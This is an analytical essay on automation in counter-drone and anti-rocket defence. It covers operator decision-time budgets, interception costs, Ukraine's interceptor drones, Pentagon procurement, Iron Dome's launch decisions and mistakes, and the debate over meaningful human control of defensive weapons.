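Armed forces want more automation because operators have too little time to assess many drones arriving together. Suppose radar detects a drone 5 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 100 seconds. If the interceptor needs 30 seconds to launch and reach it, people have 70 seconds to decide. An operator who takes 20 seconds to check and approve each engagement can handle three drones in that time. If 20 drones arrive together, the operator has 3.5 seconds for each, which is enough to glance at a symbol and press a button but not to look at a camera picture.

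In general, the time available for decisions is the detection distance divided by the drone's speed, minus the time the interceptor needs. Changing one of these quantities at a time shows which affects the result most.

| Situation | Time for decisions | Drones cleared at 20 seconds per approval | Time per drone in a swarm of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 s | 3 | 3.5 s |
| Detection at 10 km | 170 s | 8 | 8.5 s |
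| Three operators | 70 s each | 9 | 10.5 s |
| Detection at 10 km and three operators | 170 s each | all 20 | 25.5 s |
| Approval in groups of five | 70 s | 15 | 17.5 s per group |
| Jet drones at 125 m/s | 10 s | none | 0.5 s |

Doubling the detection distance more than doubles the time for decisions, because the interceptor still takes 30 seconds. With two more operators as well, people can approve all 20 engagements one by one, so a swarm of this size does not by itself force a base to hand over the decision to fire. A single operator would need to detect the drones more than 21 kilometres away. At the original detection distance, the base would need seven operators, who would also have to avoid approving the same target twice.

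Letting the operator approve drones in groups is the cheapest change, since it needs no new equipment or people. But an operator who takes 20 seconds over five drones has four seconds for each, so they mostly judge the group as a whole, perhaps deciding that everything coming from the east at that speed is hostile. They probably won't notice a friendly aircraft that the software has put in the group by mistake.

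A drone's speed reduces the time for approval the most. The drone in the starting case is slightly slow for a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Shaheds fly at up to 250 kilometres an hour, or about 70 metres a second, according to a directory of interceptors by Butterworth-Hayes. Russia's newer jet-powered versions reach 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, according to DroneXL (2026). At 450 kilometres an hour, a drone detected at 5 kilometres arrives in 40 seconds, too soon for even one approval at the normal pace. Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, crews who shoot at drones from vehicles, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

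The time budget leaves out misses. If an interceptor hits 60 per cent of the time, a perfect operator who approves one shot at each of 20 drones still lets about eight through. Keeping 30 seconds in reserve for a second shot cuts the time for decisions from 70 seconds to 40. The budget also assumes that the base has enough interceptors ready, and human decisions are not always the limiting factor. The first Patriot system that Ukraine lost faced 75 drones in succession, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, a 2025 commentary by Jack Watling for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. The defenders shot down 73 of them (97 per cent), but the Patriot was still damaged.

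### General Gainey's argument

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a symposium in Alabama that once a defence has identified a threat, its software should "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability", such as a jammer. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he added, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*.

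He reasoned that swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences, and that Russia was giving its drones more autonomy to get past them. An autonomous drone may have no radio link to jam, so a defender has to choose quickly among the remaining effectors. Gainey put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on automation. In the time budget, those additions are the changes that preserve individual approval.

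Defense One presented the speech as a call to take humans out of the decision, but Gainey's quoted words are about choosing the effector. Automating that choice is easier to defend. If software picks a gun where a jammer would have done, it usually just wastes ammunition, though a bad choice can also drop debris on a town or jam the wrong radios. But automating the choice would save less time than Gainey needs. Suppose the choice takes 8 of the operator's 20 seconds. Automating it raises the number of drones one person can clear from three to five, still far short of 20. A commander who accepts Gainey's premise about large swarms will therefore come under pressure to automate approval too.

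Defense One cites the Navy's Phalanx as a precedent, and American policy gives defensive weapons more latitude than other weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a ship in open water has few bystanders, while an airbase may be next to a town and an airport. Gainey said the system would have to discriminate accurately and positively identify threats. His case depends on this, but neither the Army nor Anduril has published error rates that would show whether Lattice can do it.

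### What it costs to stop a drone

A defence that intercepts every drone can still fail if it runs out of missiles or money. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and a missile for NASAMS, a medium-range system, slightly over $1 million, according to Air Force Times (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000. A defender who uses a Patriot would then spend about 85 times as much as the attacker. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts the drone's price at up to $100,000 or more. At $100,000, the defender would spend about 30 times as much.

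The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender saves. A $3 million missile is worth its price if it protects a power station. Scarcity is a more serious problem, because a Patriot missile spent on a drone cannot be used against a ballistic missile, which few other weapons can stop. Russia exploits this by sending foam and plywood decoys, which make up about a third of its mass attacks, according to Air Force Times. A classifier that could reliably recognise decoys would save a lot of ammunition, but each time it mistook an armed drone for a decoy, it would let a warhead through.

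Ukraine's interceptor drones usually cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and Asia Times gives a price of $2,100 for the Sting, one of the best known. Each kill costs more than a single interceptor because many launches fail. In February 2026, Ukraine's interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. Even if every sortie had used up a $5,000 interceptor, each kill would have cost about $21,000, which is less than the lowest estimate for a Shahed.

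Guns have cheap ammunition but need a lot of people. Watling writes that Ukraine's mobile fire teams, with their machine guns and searchlights, required some 50,000 personnel, and that Russia then began flying its drones above their range. Ukrainian F-16 pilots also use cannon and cheap rockets to save missiles. Fighter jets have destroyed well over 2,500 drones, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026), which summarises a RUSI study by Justin Bronk. But Bronk warns that these flights are wearing out the aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that demand from the Middle East and Europe has already strained supplies of the cheap rockets.

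Lasers have the lowest running cost. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that a shot from its experimental DragonFire laser typically costs less than £10. That figure excludes the price of the laser, and a defender must buy one for every site, so lasers suit an important fixed base better than a long border. A laser also has to hold its beam on one drone at a time and works badly in fog or heavy rain.

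### What Ukraine's interceptor drones do by themselves

Ukraine has used interceptor drones on a larger scale than anyone else. It produced 100,000 in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Its air force credits them with one in three of the Russian aerial targets it destroys. For Shaheds alone, DroneXL, citing The Economist, reports that interceptors accounted for 70 per cent of the record 1,704 that Ukraine destroyed in January 2026.

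Pilots fly most interceptor drones manually. Radar, microphones and a shared digital map show the pilot where to go. The pilot launches the interceptor, searches for the target through a thermal camera, and rams it or detonates a charge beside it. A commander in Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told Air Force Times that his pilots "mostly operate manually" because the AI features sometimes don't work. He wanted better radar. An engineer who supports Ukraine's forces also wrote in an April 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that "most interceptors are manually flown."

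Manufacturers have automated the last few seconds of an interception. According to Lange (2026), who writes a newsletter on military technology, a vision model on the interceptor analyses the camera image and locks on when its confidence that it has found a drone is high enough. The pilot can then tell the interceptor to steer itself into the target. If jamming cuts the link, the interceptor does so without a command. This is sensible engineering, because jamming is most likely close to the target, but it means the pilot can't call off the attack once the machine takes over. By then the pilot has at least chosen the target, and over a battlefield at night it is unlikely to be anything other than a drone.

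Several interceptor drones now have some autonomous guidance. The British-Ukrainian Octopus guides itself by image recognition in the final phase of flight, which Watling says significantly improves its chance of a hit. The newest versions of the Sting can lock onto a Shahed's silhouette. The Bagnet, made by Tenebris, is more autonomous. According to Butterworth-Hayes, it launches automatically, flies until it sees the target, and rams it without satellite navigation or a radio link. If it works as described, the only decision left to a person may be whether to switch it on. Ukraine's defence minister has also announced a fixed-wing interceptor whose operator, according to Lange, only has to designate the target.

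The published success rates do not separate automated from manual flights, so it is hard to tell how much this automation helps. The security council claims a mission success rate above 60 per cent, President Volodymyr Zelensky has given 68 per cent, and some specialised brigades claim 95 per cent. The February totals give about 24 per cent. These figures can all be true if they count different things, since a sortie in which the pilot never finds a target may not count as a failed mission, and elite units probably do better than average. The February totals are the most useful because what they count is clear. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes a hit three to four times more likely, but this figure is for drones that strike ground targets, which move much more slowly than targets in the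 air.

Results for Ukraine's air defence as a whole are better documented, and they show how briefly an advantage can last. In March 2026 Ukraine destroyed or suppressed 89.9 per cent of Russia's aerial targets, up from 80.2 per cent in December. Russia then sent more jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and finds that Ukraine began to intercept a smaller share of all drones. By October some units reported stopping about 80 per cent of the jets, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). In one week in late November Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jets and neutralised 91 per cent of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). That week 255 jets got past the defences, compared with roughly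 70 slower drones.

Propeller-driven interceptors are too slow to catch jets, so better software would not have prevented this setback. Automation could do more about another weakness, the pilots' dependence on their data links. A Ukrainian pilot reportedly used a Sting to bring down two Shaheds from 500 kilometres away. Remote piloting spares crews the danger of the front but requires a reliable connection. In February, when SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using illegally, some Ukrainian units also lost their connections and could not intercept anything. Euronews reported in October that new restrictions on American satellite services had again exposed how much Ukraine relies on them.

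### What the Pentagon is ordering

The American military is buying Ukrainian-style interceptors and the software to coordinate them. In March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to upgrade the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a vehicle-mounted defence with radar, cameras, a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30-millimetre gun. Defense One reported that the upgrade would make MADIS more autonomous and add a small drone that hunts other drones.

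In October 2025 the U.S. Army announced that Anduril had won its competition for counter-drone fire control. The notice, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025), mentions an evaluation in realistic conditions but gives no scores and does not name the losing bidders. In March 2026 Task Force 401 chose Anduril's Lattice, with an $87 million order that was the first under an Army agreement reported in headlines as worth $20 billion. The Army describes the $20 billion as a maximum, not a commitment, and Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said there was "no money attached to it", according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026).

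In May the task force signed a contract worth up to $500 million with Perennial Autonomy for Merops interceptors and other drones, which American forces in the Middle East were already using. The official notice, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), says that the drones have computer vision and "autonomous targeting" but that service members keep authority over lethal force. It does not explain how that authority works alongside autonomous targeting.

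A much larger round came in late September, when ten companies received agreements worth up to $4.15 billion in total. They include radar makers such as Echodyne and RADA, the detection company DroneShield, and SmartShooter, which makes a rifle sight that tracks drones. The government had committed only $50 million, about 1 per cent of the total, and the rest depended on Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026). Ross argued that a high ceiling is useful even without the cash because it helps companies raise capital and build up stock. That is plausible, but the totals are a much better guide to the Pentagon's intentions than to what any base has received.

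Defense Secretary Hegseth has tried to speed up the approvals needed before the military can use the counter-drone systems it buys. In a memorandum dated 28 September and released on 2 October, he told reviewers to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026) explains in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum covers radio frequencies, weapon safety reviews and the permission that software needs to run on military networks. Hegseth wants software permission for tested systems to take days or weeks instead of months.

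Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Task Force 401, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction also removed a deputy general counsel's planned role in legal support and fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon has not explained the change, which may reflect only a reorganisation.

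Hegseth's concern about delays and refusals is valid, as Tower 22 showed. But an official who refuses a system now creates a record that others can hold against them, while the harm from approving a bad one may not appear for years. Shared test data could offset this pressure to approve, and the September memorandum makes the task force a repository for hazard assessments. The data will help most if the tests measure how often a system selects the wrong target as carefully as how often it hits the right one.

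## Iron Dome: what the machine decides and what the crew decides

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is one of the few air defences whose public records are long enough to show what kinds of mistakes they make. It has been in service since 2011 and has shot down thousands of rockets, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have commented publicly on several of its errors. Its central calculation is ordinary physics, which makes rockets among the easiest targets for air defence, and easier than drones.

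### From launch to interception

A battery consists of a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors. It can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*.

The radar detects a rocket soon after launch and measures its position repeatedly. Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, only gravity and the air affect its path, so the software can calculate where it will land. If there were no air, a rocket that left the ground at speed v and angle θ would travel v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 metres a second and 45 degrees, that is about 16 kilometres, and the flight lasts nearly a minute. Because the distance depends on the square of the speed, a 1 per cent error in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by about 2 per cent, or 330 metres. That is accurate enough to distinguish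 a town from the fields around it, but not one street from the next. Real software also has to allow for drag, and its estimate improves as the radar takes more measurements.

The software then compares the predicted landing point with a map of defended areas. If the rocket is heading for open ground or the sea, the battery lets it fall. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence specialist, told Reuters (*Israel's Iron Dome*) that the system can handle a huge number of targets at once, and this rule is part of the reason.

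People decide which areas on the map Iron Dome protects. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defences, said in Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* that in a war with Hezbollah, crowded cities and important assets would get high priority and emptier areas less. A village could therefore go unprotected because of a choice commanders made before any rocket was fired.

For each rocket that threatens a defended area, the software looks for the best way to stop it. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes it comparing more than 800 possible interceptors per target within a few seconds. The software must choose a launcher, avoid no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, and try to destroy the rocket before it reaches the defended area.

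After launch, the interceptor flies towards the planned meeting point, receiving corrections over a data link, and then uses its own sensor to find the rocket. The interceptor's warhead must explode at the instant the two pass each other. An algorithm chooses this instant within microseconds, too fast for the crew to take part. The crew can, however, order an interceptor to destroy itself in flight. Debris from even a successful interception may kill someone below.

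### Who decides to fire

Published accounts disagree about whether anyone approves a launch. Raviv (2018), in *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be*, describes the decision as "made entirely by an automated system". Five soldiers monitor the system from a trailer, but they have no time to press a "Fire!" button because a rocket from Gaza may leave less than 15 seconds for the decision. Block (2017), in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, also classifies Iron Dome as a weapon that selects and attacks targets under human supervision. But in his abstract he calls it "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person must approve each attack.

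According to Defense Update, the software proposes a plan, and the battery fires only once the operator approves. The operator can also choose a different plan or assign a particular launcher. People who have worked in the control centre give a similar account. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, who ordered the interception of rockets fired at Eilat in February 2017, told Ynetnews that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot." He saw four targets, consulted a technician whose screen showed slightly different data, and gave the order, all in 14 seconds. An Israel Today article based partly on an interview with another operator also says that soldiers make the final decision.

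Haimovich's explanation of a mistaken launch in March 2018 is better evidence of the crew's role than admiring newspaper profiles, in which soldiers have a reason to stress their own importance. He could easily have blamed the computer, but he said that the crew had five seconds to decide, and he defended the battery commander's decision to fire. Raviv's passage, by contrast, describes what the designers intended before the system entered service. Block also lists the five posts in the control centre, and two of them are for "interception officers", a title that suggests they do more than watch.

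The best-supported conclusion is that the crew approves launches when there are few rockets, but what happens in a large barrage is much less clear. Rubin says that a launcher can fire all 20 of its interceptors in about 10 seconds, or one every half second, which is too fast for anyone to judge targets one by one. Joanna van der Merwe, writing for CEPA, counted as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021. Against such an attack, the crew must either approve interceptions in groups or let the system fire by itself, and no public source establishes which they do. Iron Dome may well have a human in the loop during small attacks but only on the loop during large ones.

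Iron Dome's software performs most of the steps before a launch, even when a person approves it. Tal Mimran, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University, calls the system "the closest system you have to real automation" in AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*. The crew mainly checks identity and context. Kisilov said the screen also shows birds and clouds, and that near Eilat his crew had to work out whether a rocket threatened Israelis or was part of the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai.

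### What a 90 per cent interception rate measures

Suppose militants fire 1,000 rockets, of which 300 are heading for defended areas. Iron Dome engages all 300 and destroys 270, so 30 get through. It has stopped 90 per cent of the rockets it engaged but only 27 per cent of those fired. The 90 per cent figure excludes the 700 rockets that fell on open ground.

During one weekend in July 2018, militants in Gaza fired about 200 rockets and mortar shells. CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018) cites a Haaretz count of 73 that struck open areas and 37 that Iron Dome intercepted, less than a fifth of all those fired. Because the count omits about 90 projectiles, an outsider cannot calculate a success rate from it.

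The rate can also stay high while the defence is failing. If the battery in the example ran out of interceptors after engaging 200 rockets and destroying 180 of them, its rate would still be 90 per cent, but 120 rockets would get through. A similar shortage may have occurred on 7 October 2023. According to Raytheon, which helps to make Iron Dome, Hamas fired several thousand rockets when Israel had fewer than 1,000 interceptors ready. Raytheon had an interest in stressing the shortage because it was promoting lasers and microwave weapons as the solution. Equipment failures can have the same effect. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* reports that a battery guarding Ashkelon malfunctioned in May 2021 and failed to intercept some rockets. The published rates come with no explanation of whether or how such rockets are counted.

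| Fighting | Published rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, November 2012 | 84% | Iron Dome |
| Gaza, July and August 2014 | 91.3% | Iron Dome |
| Hamas attack, October 2023 | about 90% | Iron Dome |
| Hamas and Hezbollah, October 2023 to May 2026 | nearly 99% | Iron Dome, according to its maker's chairman |
| Iran, June 2025 | 86% of ballistic missiles, over 99% of drones | all Israeli defences |
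| Iran, 2026 | 90% to 92% of ballistic missiles | all Israeli defences |

The figures for 2012 and 2014 come from Block, and the October 2023 figure comes from Reuters. Israel Hayom's *A decade on, Iron Dome has intercepted 2,500 rockets and counting* (2021) reports that the system had intercepted 2,500 rockets by February 2021, with an interception rate above 90 per cent.

Reuters' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles* (2026) reported that Yuval Steinitz, chairman of the state-owned manufacturer Rafael, made the 99 per cent claim in May 2026. He said Hamas and Hezbollah had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023. An improvement from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the number of rockets getting through by nine-tenths, from 30 to 3 in the example. The claim needs published data to support it, both because the improvement is so large and because Rafael has an interest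 in the figure.

The figures for Iran aren't part of the same series because they cover several layers of defence, whereas Iron Dome mainly handles rockets and drones, though it has also fired at debris from interceptions higher up, according to Janes. The June 2025 figures come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, which gives the 86 per cent as a share of missiles launched towards Israel, not of missiles engaged. For the 2026 war, JNS's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* gives the military's figure of 92 per cent for the first 400 or so missiles. Missile-defence officers later put the rate at about 90 per cent of more than 850, according to The Yeshiva World's *SMOKING GUN*. The number of missiles is also uncertain, since The New Arab's *How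 did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) gives a military count of about 650.

Haimovich worried that people would treat such numbers as a promise of safety. In 2014 he met a family out walking near Ashkelon an hour after a rocket fell there. When he told the father to go to a shelter, the man pointed to the Iron Dome battery.

### Postol's challenge

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the official rates are far too high. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2014, he argued that the success rate in November 2012 might have been 5 per cent or lower.

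Postol distinguished hitting a rocket from destroying its warhead, which is in the nose. The Tamir interceptor explodes beside its target and sprays fragments. He calculated that the fragments have a good chance of reaching the warhead only if the interceptor meets the rocket nearly head-on. In the videos of smoke trails he studied, most interceptors seemed to be chasing rockets from behind or crossing their paths from the side. He credited Israel's low casualties to sirens, shelters and the small size of the warheads.

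Defenders of the system replied that amateur videos rarely show the rocket, so the angle between it and the interceptor is a guess. The smoke trail also ends when the interceptor's motor burns out, which can be before its last turn. These are serious objections to Postol's method, but the military's radar records, which could settle the matter, are secret. The two sides also define success differently. Postol counts an interception as a failure if it breaks the rocket apart but leaves the warhead live, even when the warhead falls in a field and the town is protected.

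Deaths give a rough check on the official interception rate. Figures that Ynetnews put to Haimovich show one death for every 110 rockets in the 2008 Gaza war, before Iron Dome existed, one for every 250 in 2012 and one for every 750 in 2014. If nothing else had changed, Iron Dome would have had to stop 56 per cent of the deadly rockets in 2012 and 85 per cent in 2014 to produce these ratios. But the rockets, sirens and shelters also changed, and a handful of deaths can change the ratio substantially. In May 2021 militants fired about 4,300 rockets and 13 people died in Israel, or one for every 330 rockets. By the same calculation, the system did worse than in 2014, although the official rate had hardly changed.

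In 2018 Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, made a more careful estimate from casualties and property damage. He concluded that Iron Dome destroyed between 59 and 75 per cent of threatening rockets in 2014 but fewer than a third in 2012. Postol's estimate of 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 2014 result, and the official figure of 84 per cent for 2012 looks much too high. The system probably works well now, but no outsider has been able to confirm a success rate of 90 or 99 per cent.

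### Why rockets are an easy case

In 2014, experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross listed considerations for judging whether a weapon's autonomy is acceptable. As Block recounts, these include whether the weapon attacks objects or people, how cluttered its surroundings are, how easily it can tell targets apart and how predictable it is. Iron Dome does well by these standards. A rocket follows a path that software can calculate, and nobody is aboard it. Commanders know beforehand which area they are defending. Holding fire does no harm when a rocket is heading for empty ground.

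Israel built the system only for rockets and later upgraded it to attack drones as well, as The Times of Israel's *Iron Dome shoots down Hamas drone flown out to sea* explains. A drone has no fixed landing point. The one that hit Tel Aviv on 19 July 2024 flew from Yemen over Sudan and Egypt and out over the Mediterranean, then turned back towards the Israeli coast. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* gives the length of this route as 2,600 kilometres. For most of it, a straight line projected from the drone's course would have missed Tel Aviv by a long way. The rule that lets rockets fall on open ground therefore has no good equivalent for drones. In the example above, the software could ignore 700 of the 1,000 rockets, but a defence facing 1,000 drones can't safely ignore any that still has the range to reach something valuable.

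It is also harder to be sure that nobody is aboard a suspected drone. A rocket climbing steeply out of Gaza cannot be a passenger plane, but a low, slow object on radar may be a light aircraft, a bird or one of the defender's own drones. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome shot down IDF drone during recent operation* reports the military's confirmation that Iron Dome shot down an Israeli Skylark surveillance drone in May 2021. Haaretz reported that the crew had mistaken it for a hostile aircraft. The military said only that it was investigating, so it is unclear whether the software, the crew or poor coordination between units was mainly to blame. The smallest Skylark weighs about seven kilograms, and The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* describes it as very unlikely that such drones carry IFF.

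That error destroyed only a drone, but Haaretz also reported that a foreign aviation authority had let Israel keep its airspace open to airliners during the fighting, after Israeli officials argued that Iron Dome could distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones. The loss of the Skylark shows that this claim had limits but doesn't disprove it, since an airliner is large and broadcasts its identity.

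In the same conflict, an interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15 fighter. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the missile misidentified the jet as a target. Israel National News' *Iron Dome intercepts rockets over Ashkelon* cites a Channel 12 report that the missile was chasing a rocket when it changed direction and locked onto the plane. In both accounts, the crew on the ground noticed and blew up the interceptor, according to Israel Hayom seconds before impact. Shrapnel damaged the jet, which landed safely. The military called the event "complex" and did not say which version was right. Human supervision was clearly useful here, and it depended on the crew being able to stop an interceptor after launch. The incident also shows that people may be flying in the same airspace as an unmanned rocket.

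A known area to defend is the condition that applies best to drones. An airbase is fixed, so its commander can mark the fuel depot on a map, but troops in the field move. Iron Dome also cannot hit anything closer than about 4 kilometres. Hezbollah has exploited the weakness of troops in the open with small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These drones caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April 2026 ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch*.

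### When holding fire is no longer safe

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza. Nobody had launched a rocket. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20. At $50,000 each, they cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

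Haimovich insisted that there had been "neither a human nor technical error". Commanders had raised the system's sensitivity because of expected demonstrations in Gaza, and it detected something that behaved like a ballistic threat to the community of Zikim. Bullets follow ballistic paths, so the software may have calculated the path correctly but misidentified the object. The crew approved the launch within five seconds, presumably using the same radar data, and so repeated the mistake. According to The Jewish Press, Haimovich said he did not care at that moment whether the object was a mortar, a missile or heavy automatic fire.

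His defence is reasonable if the choice is between wasting interceptors and risking lives. But it means the important human decision was to change the sensitivity, which commanders did before the crew saw anything. The mistake also set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and led Israeli tanks to shell two Hamas positions, although no rocket had been fired. In a separate case in November 2015, a battery fired an interceptor at gunfire after an upgrade had made it more sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* reported that the military blamed another false launch on "incorrect identification".

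When a crew is unsure about a drone, both firing and holding fire are risky. An operator classified the Tel Aviv drone as harmless, so nobody fired and no siren sounded, and it killed one man. Lack of time does not explain this failure. The Times of Israel's *IDF yet to explain why extended-range drone wasn't engaged* reports that the Israeli air force tracked the drone for at least six minutes before it struck. Kisilov, by comparison, had at most 15 seconds.

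An air force official told Lappin and Binnie, in *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, that the force does not rely on automatic classification. Operators interpret the radar data themselves and discount birds, clouds and friendly aircraft. The drone came from the west, as most airliners do, while another drone was approaching from the east. But the drone from the west was flying much lower than an airliner, and a simple height rule might have flagged it. This is an argument for automated help, although the operators had already seen false blips for nine months, and a rule that flagged every low, slow object would have produced many more alarms. The Jerusalem Post also reports that the warning systems did recognise the threat when the drone was five minutes away. If so, a single misclassification does not fully explain what happened.

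The military responded by doubling the number of radar operators so that two people would watch. Two people who look at the same faint blip and expect a bird will often make the same mistake, so adding a second operator helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, if each operator missed one drone in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. A later drone from Yemen hit a building in Yavne because the air force suspected it was a civilian aircraft and had not tracked it continuously, according to i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV*.

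Results against drones have varied much more than those against rockets. By July 2024 Israel had shot down 40 of 50 drones from Gaza but only 150 of 300 from Lebanon and Syria. A year later it reported stopping over 99 per cent of drones from Iran. Distance probably explains much of the difference, since a drone from Iran takes hours to arrive and fighter jets can intercept it on the way, while one from Lebanon may arrive in minutes.

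### What carries over to AI-based counter-drone defence

A drone classifier's alarm threshold matters as much as Iron Dome's sensitivity setting did in March 2018. After a mistaken engagement, an investigator would need a record of who chose that threshold as well as which button the operator pressed. Buyers should also ask what a published success rate excludes.

The case for removing human approval is weaker for a single slow drone than for a rocket. Approval is worth more when the operator has information that the software did not use, and operators rarely have time to get any when the target is a rocket. A single slow drone often leaves them enough time to look at a camera picture or ask someone. In July 2014, an Israeli officer who spotted a drone coming from Gaza radioed the commander of the air force for permission before firing a Patriot missile at it.

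Iron Dome's opponents have also learned its limits. Van der Merwe describes how militants fired larger barrages and used rockets with flight times too short for an interception. She warns that engineers cannot update the system fast enough at the height of a battle. A trained classifier has the same weakness, because an enemy can change a drone's shape or sound more easily than the defender can collect new examples and retrain the software.

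Iron Dome's thousands of interceptions are good evidence that software can predict where a rocket will land, but they are almost no evidence that a classifier can distinguish an armed drone from a hobbyist's. More radar measurements steadily improve the estimate of a rocket's path, but a classifier that was not trained on a certain kind of aircraft may keep misidentifying that aircraft with high confidence, however many observations it receives.

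Cheaper weapons will make identification errors more important. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Israel tested an upgraded Iron Dome together with a laser called Iron Beam, and that the Iron Dome control centre managed both. The laser needs four or five seconds to destroy a target, and each shot costs a few dollars. INSS's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that an earlier version of such a laser had already shot down dozens of drones. A crew firing $50,000 missiles has a financial reason to hesitate over a doubtful target. With the laser, the only reason left is the fear of hitting the wrong thing, so a defence with cheap shots needs better identification.

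A commander can close the airspace around a base so that anything flying there is suspect, which restores some of the conditions that make rockets easy to identify as threats. This would work for a few hours at a remote outpost, but it is much harder at a busy airbase, which has to keep its own aircraft flying and may share the sky with a civilian airport.

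## What counts as human control of a defensive weapon

A commander who closes the airspace around a base and switches its guns to automatic has decided to use force but has not approved any particular shot. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether that amounts to human control. Many want "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon can meet the Pentagon's standard without meeting the other.

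### Two standards

Meaningful human control requires that a person understand a use of force and be able to judge it. If the person at the console can't tell what the weapon is about to hit, the control is not meaningful, however reliable the weapon is. According to Bode and Watts, the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Campaigners want a treaty against weapons that fall short of this minimum standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states backed the standard in a joint statement to the UN's expert group in September 2025.

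Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate" human judgement but sets no minimum. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Under this standard, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without seeing any of its targets.

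Suppose an airbase expects a swarm, and its commander sets an automatic gun to fire at any slow object approaching from the east. The crew has trained on the gun, its display shows that it is working, and an operator can stop it with a switch. Twenty objects arrive, leaving the operator 3.5 seconds for each. The department could call this an appropriate level of judgement, since it has accepted a similar arrangement on warships for decades. But it is not meaningful human control, because if one of the objects were an ambulance helicopter, the operator could not find out in time.

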